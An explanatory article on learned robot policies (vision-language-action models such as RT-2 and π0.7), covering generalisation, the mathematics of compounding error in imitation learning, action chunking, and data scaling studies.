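# Learned AI in robot bodies: how physical embodiment changes generalisation, failure and evaluation

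## What changes when a learned model controls a body

Robot learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with controlling robots. Engineers once wrote by hand how an arm should reach, grip and lift. In robot learning, they train a model on recorded examples or on the robot's own attempts, and the model produces the motor commands. A *policy* is the learned function that turns what a robot senses, together with an instruction, into motor commands. An *embodiment* is the body that a policy controls, with its particular joints, grippers, sensors and dynamics.

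In July 2023 Google DeepMind announced a robot policy called RT-2. Its researchers took vision-language models (VLMs), which train on images and text and output text, and trained them further to output robot actions. Researchers call the result a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* counts Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that use this design, but leaves open whether it will last. A VLA is built mostly like a chatbot, but it takes in the robot's state along with images and text, and it outputs movements. Roboticists disagree about how much this difference matters, and in particular about whether a model in a body generalises differently, fails differently and needs different tests.

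### One control cycle

Suppose a two-armed robot in a kitchen has to put a mug in a cupboard, and the policy is π0.7, which the company Physical Intelligence published in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a network of about 5 billion parameters. Some 4 billion of these belong to a VLM. Another 860 million form the "action expert", a smaller network that reads the VLM's internal activations and outputs motion. One cycle runs like this:

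1. Up to four cameras supply images: one in front, one on each wrist and, on mobile robots, one behind. Up to six earlier frames per camera, a second apart, can go in as well. So do the current positions of the robot's joints.
2. The prompt holds the task ("put the mug in the cupboard") and usually a nearer step ("open the cupboard door"), which comes from a person or from a second model of the same design. It also holds labels for speed, quality and mistakes. At run time the operators always request quality 5 out of 5 and no mistakes.
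3. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future commands. In π0.7 a chunk has 50 commands, which is one second of motion on a robot that takes 50 commands a second.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, so 0.3 or 0.5 seconds' worth, and a newer chunk replaces the rest. Beneath the model a conventional controller drives each joint towards its commanded position, with more force the further away the joint still is.
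5. New images go in and the cycle repeats. If the whole job takes 30 seconds, that makes 60 to 100 cycles. One complete attempt of this kind is a *rollout*.

The prompt can also include images of what the cameras should show a few seconds later, generated by a separate *world model*. The term normally means a learned model that predicts what a robot will observe after an action, but the one in π0.7 predicts images from the instruction for the next step, without taking the motor commands as input.

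Training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

where *o* stands for the recent observations, *C* for the prompt, *a* for the next *H* actions, and 𝒟 for the training data. (The action expert optimises an approximation to this.) In words: given what the robot saw and what the prompt asked for, make the recorded actions probable. When the data consist of good *demonstrations*, each a recording of one task with its observations and actions, the method is *behaviour cloning*, the supervised learning of a policy from demonstrations. Many demonstrations come from *teleoperation*, in which a person drives the robot remotely. Ai and colleagues added failed attempts and the rollouts of earlier models, with labels for quality, so that a prompt can later ask for the good kind. Nothing else in the formula measures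 whether the mug ends up in the cupboard.

### Five differences from answering a question

A language model given the question "Where do the mugs go?" outputs one token after another from a fixed vocabulary, then stops.

Robot actions, such as joint positions, are continuous and have no fixed vocabulary, and there are often several good actions with bad ones in between. If half of the demonstrators lift a mug by its handle and half by its rim, a model that learns the average will send the gripper to a spot where it holds neither. Ai and colleagues attribute the failure of naive training on mixed data to this averaging. Their action expert uses flow matching, which learns to turn random noise into one of several distinct answers. Still, the gap between tokens and motions is partly a matter of engineering. RT-2 divided each dimension of movement into 256 bins and wrote actions as tokens, losing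 some precision, and π0.7 itself uses tokenised actions to train its VLM.

The robot also works in a *closed loop*, where each action changes the next observation, which in turn shapes the next action. Two of the cameras are on the wrists, so even a harmless movement changes the view. If the gripper closes a centimetre early and tips the mug over, the next image shows a mug on its side, perhaps in a position that no demonstration contains. A difference between the situations in training and those in use is called a *distribution shift*, and here the policy's own action caused it. Small errors can compound this way. Chunks weaken this feedback a little, because for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds the robot follows commands that the model computed from an older view.

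A robot also has to react in time to events such as a falling mug, whereas a chatbot's user can wait. On one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, π0.7 takes 38 milliseconds to produce each chunk of actions in its most basic form, and up to 127 with memory and picture goals switched on. The arm keeps moving in the meantime, so Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training to make each new chunk continue smoothly from the motion already under way. The picture goals take 1.25 seconds on four H100s, which is far too long to wait, so the robot keeps using the old picture until the new one arrives. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began to offer its latest models from the cloud (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). A robot that depends on this service must also allow time for data to travel over the network.

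Contact physics has no counterpart in text. Whether a mug slips from a robot's grip depends on its weight, friction and how hard the fingers press, and cameras show these poorly or not at all. A mug with a heavy base can look exactly like a light one but need a different grip. Ai and colleagues define the model's observation as camera images and joint positions, with no separate reading of force or touch, so the model has to infer contact from its visible effects.

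Last, a robot can cause damage that running the model again won't undo, such as a broken mug, and its performance is harder to measure. A researcher can put the same question to a language model a thousand times from an identical start. With a robot, someone has to set the scene up again before each rollout, and it is never quite the same. For *RDT2* (2026), a VLA whose pretraining used no robot data, researchers ran 1,000 trials of one picking task to check that their *success rate*, the share of rollouts that finish the task, had settled. Few tasks get that many trials. Researchers also report a *progress score*, which gives partial credit for completed stages, partly because it gets more information out of each trial. In the π0.7 tests, for example, taking out the trash is scored out of 12 points. Nobody has to reset a simulated scene by hand, which is part of the appeal of *sim-to-real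 transfer*, which means running a policy on a physical robot after training it wholly or partly in simulation. It often goes with *domain randomisation*, in which engineers vary the simulator's looks and physics during training so that reality resembles one more variation.

A software agent, meaning a language model that runs commands on a computer and reads the results, shares some of these properties. It works in a closed loop, because a bad edit to a file changes the next error message. Some of its actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, although engineers can often copy the whole machine beforehand and restart from the copy, which they cannot do with a kitchen. It only occasionally has to act in real time, as in a live auction. Nearly all its actions are discrete, and it does not have to deal with contact physics. So when a robot policy drifts off course, the cause may be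 that it acts in a closed loop, as software agents also do, rather than that it has a body.

### What "generalisation" can refer to

A claim that a policy "generalises" means little until someone says to what. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, call its measurement "the Wild West of modern robotics", with each group testing something different in its own set-up. They define a task by its starting states, its instruction and a rule for success. Then they change one thing and ask what has changed for the policy. The change is visual if the initial images differ, semantic if the wording differs, and behavioural if an expert would now have to act differently. Paint the mug blue and only the image changes. Ask for "the thing I drink coffee from" and only the wording does. Hide a weight in its base and only the required motion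 does. Many changes combine these kinds, and Gao and colleagues sort them into 22 axes in all. For most purposes five coarser axes will do:

- New objects. Swapping a carrot for a zucchini, one of their examples, changes image, wording and motion together.
- New places. Ai and colleagues took π0.7 into four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data.
- New instructions, where the motion may be familiar and the phrasing is not: "pick up the object I would use to eat soup".
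- New tasks. π0.7 could spin a desk fan or scoop rice into a cooker on request, though nobody had collected data for either. Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer was too long a job for a single request, and a person had to talk the robot through the steps.
- New bodies. *Cross-embodiment transfer* means doing on one robot a task learned from data of another.

Published lists of the types of generalisation differ. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, separates environment, object, instruction and embodiment but has no category for new tasks. It does define *zero-shot* generalisation as performing a task with no training data specific to that task, which is roughly the common meaning, but usage varies widely. In *RDT2*, the term meant that the robot, scene, object and instruction were all new at once. The tasks were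 simple ones such as picking, wiping and pressing a button, and the researchers concede that the success rate "is not high". Ai and colleagues report zero-shot shirt folding on an industrial arm, meaning that the training data from that arm covered other tasks but not laundry. Dyna Robotics (2026), a company that sells robots to hotels and laundromats, uses the term for performance at new customer sites. These tests differ so much in difficulty that their success rates should not be ranked together.

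Even when the axis is named, it can be hard to tell whether a task is new. Ai and colleagues report success often above 90% on tasks that π0.7 had trained on, against 60 to 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They also acknowledge that, with a dataset this large, they cannot say for certain which tasks are unseen. For example, nobody had recorded the robot loading an air fryer, but similar appliances appeared in human video and outside datasets. The 60 to 80% range therefore measures success on tasks for which nobody deliberately collected data, which is weaker evidence of generalisation than success on tasks unlike anything in the data.

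### Three positions

In May 2025, ICRA, the largest robotics research conference, ended with a formal debate on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes roboticists as divided, and Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues published the arguments that August in *Data will solve robotics and automation* (2025). At least three views of how a body affects a learned model underlie the debate.

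One view is that a body is only another source of data. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2 and π0.7, comes close to this view. In one RT-2 test, researchers put a can of Coca-Cola among framed photographs and told the robot to move it to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. Hausman, quoted in Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, took this to show that knowledge from the internet could connect to robot motions. If that holds widely, robot recordings need only link existing knowledge to motions, and the approach that worked for language, training one large model on as much varied data as possible, should work for robots too. It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* tentatively leans the same way. Dyna Robotics goes furthest. It says its DYNA-2 model learned physical intuition from over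 a million hours of first-person human video, with no robot data in pretraining. That claim comes from a press release, so it is poor evidence that the view is right.

Controlling a body changes the learning problem. Ken Goldberg of UC Berkeley and Ambi Robotics, who organised the debate, estimates the shortage of robot data at 100,000 years' worth. His editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) proposes conventional engineering as the remedy. There are reasons for this view besides the cost of data. Web text contains no motor commands and very little information about forces, and a policy that copies people has to act in situations created by its own mistakes, which good demonstrations seldom show. More of the same data may therefore help less than a better controller, a physical model or a different training method. Even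 π0.7 uses a classical controller for the last stage of control. This view is compatible with valuing scale, and a speaker whom MIT CSAIL quotes expected that robotics would "probably need both data and models".

**A body is needed for understanding.** This is the oldest of the three claims and the hardest to test. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) rejected building an intelligent system from separate processing units that pass representations to one another. His robots instead ran many activities in parallel, each connected directly to the world through perception and action, and they moved around ordinary offices without supervision. In a companion memo, *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argued that the architecture of computers had steered researchers towards a model of thought quite unlike animal intelligence. He wanted evolution to guide the work instead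 (Jordanous, 2020). These arguments are about how to build intelligence, and the claim that nothing without a body can understand goes further. The case for it is that a word like "heavy" or "slippery" gets its meaning from lifting and dropping things, and that a system trained on descriptions has only other people's reports of doing so.

A VLA reverses the order of Brooks's programme by learning web-scale representations before it controls a body. If the knowledge in them transfers to grasping and pouring as readily as it did to recognising Taylor Swift's photograph, the strong claim about understanding becomes difficult to maintain. However, recognising a face in a photograph requires little physical skill, so a model that can do it could still crush the can when gripping it.

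## Mathematical results on how small errors grow

A policy trained by behaviour cloning may choose its teacher's action 99.9% of the time on held-out recordings and still fail when it runs. That figure doesn't measure how the policy acts in states it reaches only through its own mistakes, such as the tipped-over mug. In those states, it is more likely to make another mistake. Roboticists call this *compounding error*.

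The standard theory of supervised learning assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as training examples, whatever the model outputs. This is reasonable for a photo classifier, because mislabelling one photo doesn't change the next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the assumption fails for imitation learning, where the model's actions affect its later inputs, and calculated how much error can result.

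### The T²ε bound

In the notation of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the result is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

- π* is the teacher's policy (the literature calls the teacher the "expert") and π is the learned one.
- T is the number of steps in the task.
- J is the expected total cost of a run of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1.
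- ε is the probability that π picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. A test on held-out demonstrations estimates this number.

The proof for a deterministic expert compares the two policies from the same starting state, with the same random events. They pass through identical states until they first disagree, so the chance that they first disagree at a given step is at most the error rate measured on the expert's data at that step. Summed over T steps, the chance of any disagreement is at most Tε. After a disagreement, the learned policy may reach states the data never covered, where its cost could be as high as 1 at every step, or at most T in total. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T × Tε = T²ε.

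Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem in which the extra cost grows as it does under the worst-case assumption, so nobody can prove a better bound from ε alone without further assumptions about the task.

### An example with numbers

A task of 500 steps lasts ten seconds at 50 commands a second. If the policy has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of a run without any error is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. About 39% of runs therefore contain at least one error.

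Suppose the policy never gets back on course after an error. By step t it has gone wrong with probability 1 − 0.999^t, and the average number of steps off course is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{500}\left(1 - 0.999^{t}\right) \approx 107$$

That average includes the runs without errors. A run that does go wrong spends about 271 of its 500 steps off course. (The bound allows 250 steps on average, because it charges the full 500 even for an error near the end.)

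If the policy corrects every error immediately, so that each lasts a single step, the average falls to 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 steps. Doubling the task to 1,000 steps raises this average to 1, but it raises the average without correction from 107 to 368.

Both policies have the same ε, so they would get the same score on held-out demonstrations, although one spends over 200 times as long off course as the other.

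### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect training data in the states that the learned policy actually reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works like this:

1. The expert performs the task several times, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy runs, mistakes included. In early rounds the expert can take a random share of the steps, so that the run does not go to waste in states that a better policy would never visit.
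3. For every state in the run, the expert supplies the action it would have taken there. These answers serve only as training labels.
4. The engineers add them to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. They repeat from step 2 and keep the policy that does best in validation.

To see why this makes growth linear, let u be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Start with a run in which the expert takes every step. Then give the learner the first step, then the first two, and so on until it takes all T. Each change adds at most u, and only when the learner disagrees with the expert at the step in question. So

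$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon$$

In this formula, ε is instead the rate of disagreement in the states that the *learner* visits. Behaviour cloning does nothing to keep that rate low, while DAgger trains on those states.

How much this helps depends on u. If the expert needs ten steps to recover from any error, u is about 10 and the policy in the example above spends about 5 steps off course. If the mug has smashed, no expert can recover, so u can be as large as T and the error can again grow quadratically with T. DAgger can therefore teach a policy to correct mistakes, but it helps little when recovery is impossible.

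The guarantee also requires a number of rounds that grows with uT, a single policy that can fit the expert's answers in all the states visited, and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally lack. Ross and colleagues nevertheless found that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a kart in a 3D racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. On a physical robot, step 3 would require a person to specify the right motor command in thousands of unusual situations without driving the robot, so in practice correction data often come from a person taking over the controls.

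### Whether the length of the task has to matter

For years the accepted lesson was that cloning has a quadratic cost and that interaction with the expert removes it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute this. They analyse cloning with the log loss, which penalises a policy by log(1/p) for giving the expert's action a probability of p. Language models train on the same loss, and π0.7's training objective belongs to the same family. For a deterministic expert, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

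$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

J now measures reward instead of cost, n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and R is the most reward that a whole run can earn. T does not appear in the bound. If a task earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, R is 1 whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the loss grows linearly with T, even without DAgger. With a million candidate policies, R = 1 and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is about 140/n, so 1,400 demonstrations would keep the learner within 10 percentage points of the expert's success rate. A real network can represent far more than a million policies, so this figure does not show how much data one would need in practice.

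This is consistent with the T²ε bound. Ross and Bagnell limit the chance of an error anywhere in the run by multiplying a per-step error rate by T, whereas Foster and colleagues limit that chance directly. The log loss summed over a demonstration is the negative log of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so training with it amounts to fitting whole runs. In the example, more demonstrations would lower the 39%, and the guaranteed upper limit on it would be the same for 500 steps as for 5,000.

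The result rests on assumptions of its own:

- The expert's policy must be among those that training can choose from. If even the best available policy disagrees with the expert at some fixed rate per step, the factor T can return.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all robot policies do. With separate parameters for each step, DAgger keeps its advantage.
- The expert must be deterministic. With a random expert, the loss shrinks only with 1/√n, and in tasks that pay at every step the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T². Interaction does not generally remove this cost either.

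Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with neural networks as experts, and gave each imitator the same architecture as its expert so that the first assumption held. Longer tasks did not noticeably widen the gap between imitator and expert in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure with continuous joint commands, or in the Atari game BeamRider. The gap widened with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network for longer strings.

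Human teachers are a harder case because they can break the first assumption. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes demonstrations of opening a drawer in which the person reaches the handle, pauses for several steps and then pulls. The image hardly changes during the pause. A policy whose only input is the current image has no record of how long it has waited, so it learns to pull with some probability at each step, which isn't what the person did. The expert is therefore outside the set of available policies.

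### Continuous actions

The bounds so far count an action as either the same as the expert's or different. That suits a text model's tokens, but if the expert turns a joint to 0.31742 radians, a learned policy will output something like 0.31739, which counts as different. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that even for smooth functions of a single number, a learner with n perfect examples can get within about 1/n of the right answer and still have a 100% chance of missing the exact value. Setting ε = 1 turns Ross and Bagnell's bound into T², which is useless because the quantity it bounds cannot exceed T. RT-2's 256 bins per dimension make exact matches possible again, but leave a rounding error inside each bin.

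The useful question is then whether a policy that is *nearly* right stays nearly right. A toy version of Simchowitz and colleagues' argument has a single number x for how far the robot has strayed, and an action a that shifts it:

$$x_{t+1} = \pm 1.05\,x_t + a_t$$

The expert knows whether the sign is plus or minus and cancels any deviation. Its demonstrations therefore stay at x = 0, where the sign makes no difference, so the learner cannot infer the sign from them. If the learner responds in proportion to the deviation, with a = c·x, the deviation is multiplied at each step by 1.05 + c for one sign and by −1.05 + c for the other. For any c, at least one of these factors has a magnitude of 1.05 or more. With that sign, an error of 0.1 millimetres grows to at least 13 millimetres after 100 steps.

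In the toy example, the error grows even if the learner does nothing. The theorem covers systems that look much safer, in which any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, whether the system is left alone or controlled by the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two such systems that produce identical demonstrations. Any policy of the permitted kind that imitates the expert well on the demonstrated states will destabilise one of them. When the policy runs on that system, its error is at least on the order of 1.05^T times its error on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. This holds for every training method that uses only demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning.

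The theorem assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics and that its policy is smooth, depends only on the current state and has the same randomness in every state. If the system can be unstable without the expert, the error can grow like 2^T even without these restrictions on the policy, provided the state has enough dimensions. But if the expert keeps the system stable and its demonstrations spread widely enough around its usual path, plain cloning works and the error grows at most linearly in T. Adding random noise to the expert's actions can provide that spread, because the recordings then include small deviations and the responses to them. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), this makes DAgger's repeated questions to the expert unnecessary, at least in theory.

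Simchowitz and colleagues also ran their construction in simulation. During training, the loss on held-out demonstrations fell while the error in rollouts rose. Sending random commands worked better than any learned policy, because the system settled by itself when the policy was not controlling it.

The two sets of theorems are compatible because they cover different situations. Foster and colleagues assume that training can recover the distribution of the expert's whole runs. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this can be impossible with continuous actions and a deterministic expert, and that in the worst case coming close is not enough. How near a real robot is to that worst case remains an open question. Walker2d also has continuous actions and showed no such growth in errors. Many robot arms also take positions as commands, so the arm's next position is roughly the one commanded, however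 far off it was before. Lazzati and colleagues calculate that under this approximation errors grow quadratically instead of exponentially. I expect the quadratic result to be the better guide for an arm moving through free space, but a mug that is starting to tip is closer to the unstable case, because commanding the arm's position does not determine the mug's.

### What action chunks gain

The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues does not cover policies such as π0.7, because they predict action chunks and their randomness varies with the state. On the hard construction, chunks of four and eight actions reduced the error. An intuitive explanation is that a chunked policy makes fewer decisions. With chunks of 25 actions, the 500-step task has 20 decisions instead of 500. If each decision still had a 0.1% chance of error, 2% of runs would go wrong instead of 39%.

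Lazzati and colleagues tested this explanation and found it wanting. They compared chunked policies with *delayed* ones, which choose a fresh action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one. In theory it gets the same benefit as a chunked policy anyway. If ε is the prediction error, and if differences between two states do not grow by themselves, a one-step policy can lose on the order of 2^T·ε. Chunks of k steps, or a delay of k steps, bring this down to

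$$(k+1)^{T/k}\,\varepsilon$$

For T = 20 and k = 10, the factor drops from about a million to 121. It drops because an older observation comes from a time when the policy had strayed less, so it looks more like the training data. The result assumes that the policy can predict the expert's action k steps ahead as accurately as it predicts the next action. Human demonstrations fit this assumption surprisingly well. On 90 simulated household tasks from the Libero benchmark, the image from ten steps before was the best predictor of a person's current action.

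The success rates, in percent, support part of this account:

| Simulated tasks | One step at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, a fixed delay performs about as well as chunks, or better. On Tool Hang it recovers only half the gain, so something else must help too. Lazzati and colleagues argue that a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different past moments, and so behaves like a group of models whose errors partly cancel. Picking a random delay at each step, which uses all these predictions, closes most of the gap. They report the same pattern on physical robots.

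### What chunks and delay cost

If π0.7 carried out all 50 commands of a chunk, it would move for one second without using new observations. A mug that falls off a 90-centimetre worktop as the chunk begins hits the floor in about 0.43 seconds, so even if the robot switched to a newer chunk after half a second, the mug would already have landed.

Computing time adds to the delay. Suppose the robot takes a new image every 25 commands and the mug slips just after an image is taken. The next image comes half a second later, and in π0.7's slowest case the new chunk takes another 127 milliseconds, so up to 0.63 seconds pass before the arm responds. A faster model shortens only the computing time. Taking images more often shortens the wait for the next image, but gives up some of the benefit of chunking.

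The simplest way to execute chunks of commands is to stop at the end of each one and wait for the next, but this makes the robot jerky and slow. The alternative is to compute the next chunk while the current one is still running. By the time the new chunk arrives, its first few commands are out of date, so the robot skips them. If the old chunk was moving the arm toward a mug's handle and the new one moves it toward the rim, the arm lurches when the robot switches.

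Several methods can smooth the transition between chunks. ACT, one of the two policies that introduced chunking in its current form, averages the overlapping predictions for each moment. In Lazzati and colleagues' experiments, an equally weighted average raised success on Libero-90 from 89.2% to 92.7% but lowered it on Tool Hang from 75.2% to 42.2%. Other methods change how the policy generates a new chunk so that it agrees with the previous one, and π0.7's training with simulated delays has the same purpose. Lazzati and colleagues also list, but do not test, methods that vary the chunk length, for example by using a world model to decide when to switch to a new chunk.

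The finding that delay can be harmless, or even useful, holds for tasks like opening a drawer, where little moves unless the robot moves it, but not for catching a mug. The person in the recordings was also in no hurry, so an old image was enough to predict the next action.

### What carries over to text

A text model that reads its own output also works in a closed loop, and the T²ε bound applies to it unchanged. Ross and colleagues cite an earlier example without a robot, from Kääriäinen (2006), in which a model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item and then has to run on its own predictions. With an error rate of 0.1% and 500 items, his formula gives about 92 mistakes on average, close to the 107 steps of the robot that never recovers. DAgger applies as well, and Ross and colleagues used it to read words character by character.

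The results of Foster and colleagues fit text better than they fit robots. Tokens are discrete, and language models already train on the log loss and use the same parameters at every position. But human writers are far from deterministic, so the slower 1/√n rate applies. A text model may also have a smaller u, because it can retract a wrong sentence in the next one without having broken anything.

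The results on exponential error growth apply only to continuous quantities. A token is right or wrong for the purpose at hand, so text has no counterpart to an error of 0.1 millimetres that grows by 5% a step. The theory of why chunks and delayed observations help relies on the same kind of gradual drift, so it does not transfer to text either. Delay does harm only if the world changes while the model computes, which is rarely the case for a text model.

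## Training data: scaling studies and ablations

In Foster and colleagues' bound, a cloned policy improves as the number of demonstrations grows. The bound assumes that each demonstration is an independent sample of the situations in which the robot will work. A hundred recordings from one kitchen violate that assumption if the robot is to work in other kitchens, because they sample only one kitchen. The theory therefore does not establish how much data a robot needs in practice or which recordings are worth collecting.

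### Sources of robot data

Most training data for robot policies come from the four sources below. Simulators supply more, at the price of simulated physics.

| Source | What it records | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Camera images, joint positions and the exact commands that moved the robot | Variety of places; force and touch |
| A hand-held gripper that a person carries | Images from the gripper's camera and the path of the gripper | Joint commands for a particular arm; how hard the person squeezed |
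| Video of people at work | Images from a huge range of places and chores | Robot commands of any kind; force and touch; a body like the robot's |
| A policy's own runs | The same as teleoperation, including the policy's mistakes | Any assurance that the behaviour is worth copying |

Each hour of teleoperation data takes at least an hour of a robot's time and a trained operator's time. *EgoHumanoid* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that walk and handle objects at the same time, reports that hardware and safety limits confine teleoperation of such robots to the laboratory. In *π0.7*, Ai and colleagues report that their heavy industrial arms were harder to teleoperate than the light arms on which they had recorded most of their laundry folding.

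A person can record training demonstrations without a robot by doing the task with a hand-held gripper like the robot's. Software works out the gripper's path by tracking visual features of the room through the video. The tracking can fail in front of plain surfaces.

Ordinary video of people is even easier to collect. The humanoid robot company Figure gathers it through a phone app and wearable cameras for a dataset called Index. According to Levi's *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, a column in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, Figure claims over 86,000 active contributors a week and about 35 minutes of new video every second. But someone has to translate the human movements into robot actions. *EgoHumanoid* did this by adjusting the camera view and converting the movements into actions its robot could perform, then trained on human and robot recordings together.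 This worked 51% better than training on robot data alone, with the largest gains in places the robot had not seen.

Force and touch are the largest omission from human video. Someone lifting a mug feels its weight and grips harder if it starts to slip, but a video shows only the mug going up. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a policy that reads sensors in the robot's fingertips, whereas the original Helix read only images and joint positions. Phone video has no touch readings, so a model trained mainly on it has to learn how to use such sensors from a much smaller amount of robot data. This may help explain why one of Figure's first successes with human video alone, described in *Project Go-Big*, was walking through cluttered rooms, a task in which the hands touch nothing.

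### What the "data gap" measures

Goldberg's 100,000 years refer to the time a person would need to read the text that goes into a large language model. His figure is easy to reproduce approximately. Assume a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, three-quarters of a word per token, and a reader who manages 250 words a minute and never sleeps:

$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{250 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365} \approx 86{,}000 \text{ years}$$

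Robot datasets are tiny on this scale. Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from 22 kinds of robot, holds over a million recordings. Assuming 30 seconds each, they total about a year. The million hours of human video used for DYNA-2 total 114 years. If Index really grows by 35 minutes of video a second, it gains 2,100 years of video per year and would take about 48 years to reach 100,000.

The size of the gap between text and robot data depends on the unit. An hour of reading covers about 20,000 tokens, while a robot that takes 50 commands a second records 180,000 commands in an hour. Comparing tokens with commands, rather than hours with hours, therefore makes the gap nine times smaller. But neighbouring commands are nearly identical, so a policy learns little from most of them. Measured in time, the gap also triples if the reader reads for only eight hours a day.

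The comparison also overstates how much experience a robot with a narrow job needs. A robot that only folds towels clearly needs less than a language model that has to cover law, chemistry and French.

Closing the gap by teleoperation alone would take 100,000 years, or 876 million hours, of operator time. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the operators would cost about $17.5 billion, excluding the cost of buying and repairing robots.

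### Repetition against variety

When data are this expensive, it matters whether to record more demonstrations in the same scene or in a new one. Lin and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They used hand-held grippers to record over 40,000 demonstrations, about 90% of them usable, and ran more than 15,000 rollouts on physical robots.

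The study focused on two tasks: pouring water from a bottle into a mug and then putting the bottle on a coaster, and placing a computer mouse on its mat, facing forwards. For each task, the researchers made three datasets: 32 objects in one place, one object in 32 places, and 32 places with a different object in each. Every object or place had 120 demonstrations. They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the objects or places, using all of the demonstrations or only a fraction, so they could change variety and repetition separately.

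All tests used objects or places that were not in the training data. A tester gave each stage of a task up to 3 points, and Lin and colleagues scaled the total so that a perfect run scored 1. To limit bias, the tester ran several policies in random order from the same starting positions.

The results roughly followed a power law,

$$Y = \beta X^{\alpha}$$

where Y is the shortfall from a perfect score, X is the number of training objects, places or place-object pairs, and β and α are fitted constants, with α negative. For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 in new places with new objects would take 1,191 pairs. With 32 pairs, and 50 demonstrations of each, the policy scored 0.933. Taken together, these two numbers imply an α of about −0.5, so halving the shortfall takes nearly four times as many pairs.

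That prediction is somewhat doubtful, because each line is fitted to only six points and 1,191 is 37 times the largest number tested. The formula also has the shortfall shrink towards zero as data grows, but some errors may remain however much data one adds. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but had too few points to estimate the remaining error.

The number of demonstrations followed no such law. A larger dataset, with 16 places and four objects in each, had over 6,400 demonstrations of each task, but performance stopped improving at about 800. With 8, 16 and 32 place-object pairs, performance levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. Adding objects in each place helped when there were few places, but hardly at all once there were 16.

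A likely reason is that recordings from one room share a table, a lamp and a background. A policy can use any of these to locate the bottle, and correcting this requires a recording from a different room. New objects were less difficult than new places, and eight training objects were enough for a score above 0.8 on unseen ones.

To check their advice, Lin and colleagues applied it to two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of rollouts across eight unseen places. Success rates varied considerably between places, with standard deviations of 17 and 14 percentage points.

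Each of these policies did only one task, so the law does not cover new tasks. Their performance also depended on more than variety in the robot data, because the visual part of the network had already been trained on a large collection of photographs. When Lin and colleagues started the same network from random weights instead, its score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

### A hundred homes

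Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) extends the question from single tasks to a model that performs many. That April, the company tested wheeled robots with arms in homes absent from the training data, asking them to put dishes in the sink, make a bed or clear a bedroom floor.

The researchers varied the number of different environments in the training data and compared each version with a model that had also trained on data from the test homes. Performance rose steadily with the number of environments. At about 100, it came close to that of the comparison model, so for these chores, training in that many environments nearly removed the disadvantage of working in an unfamiliar home. Other causes of failure remained. Physical Intelligence says the model often makes mistakes both in what it decides to do and in how it moves.

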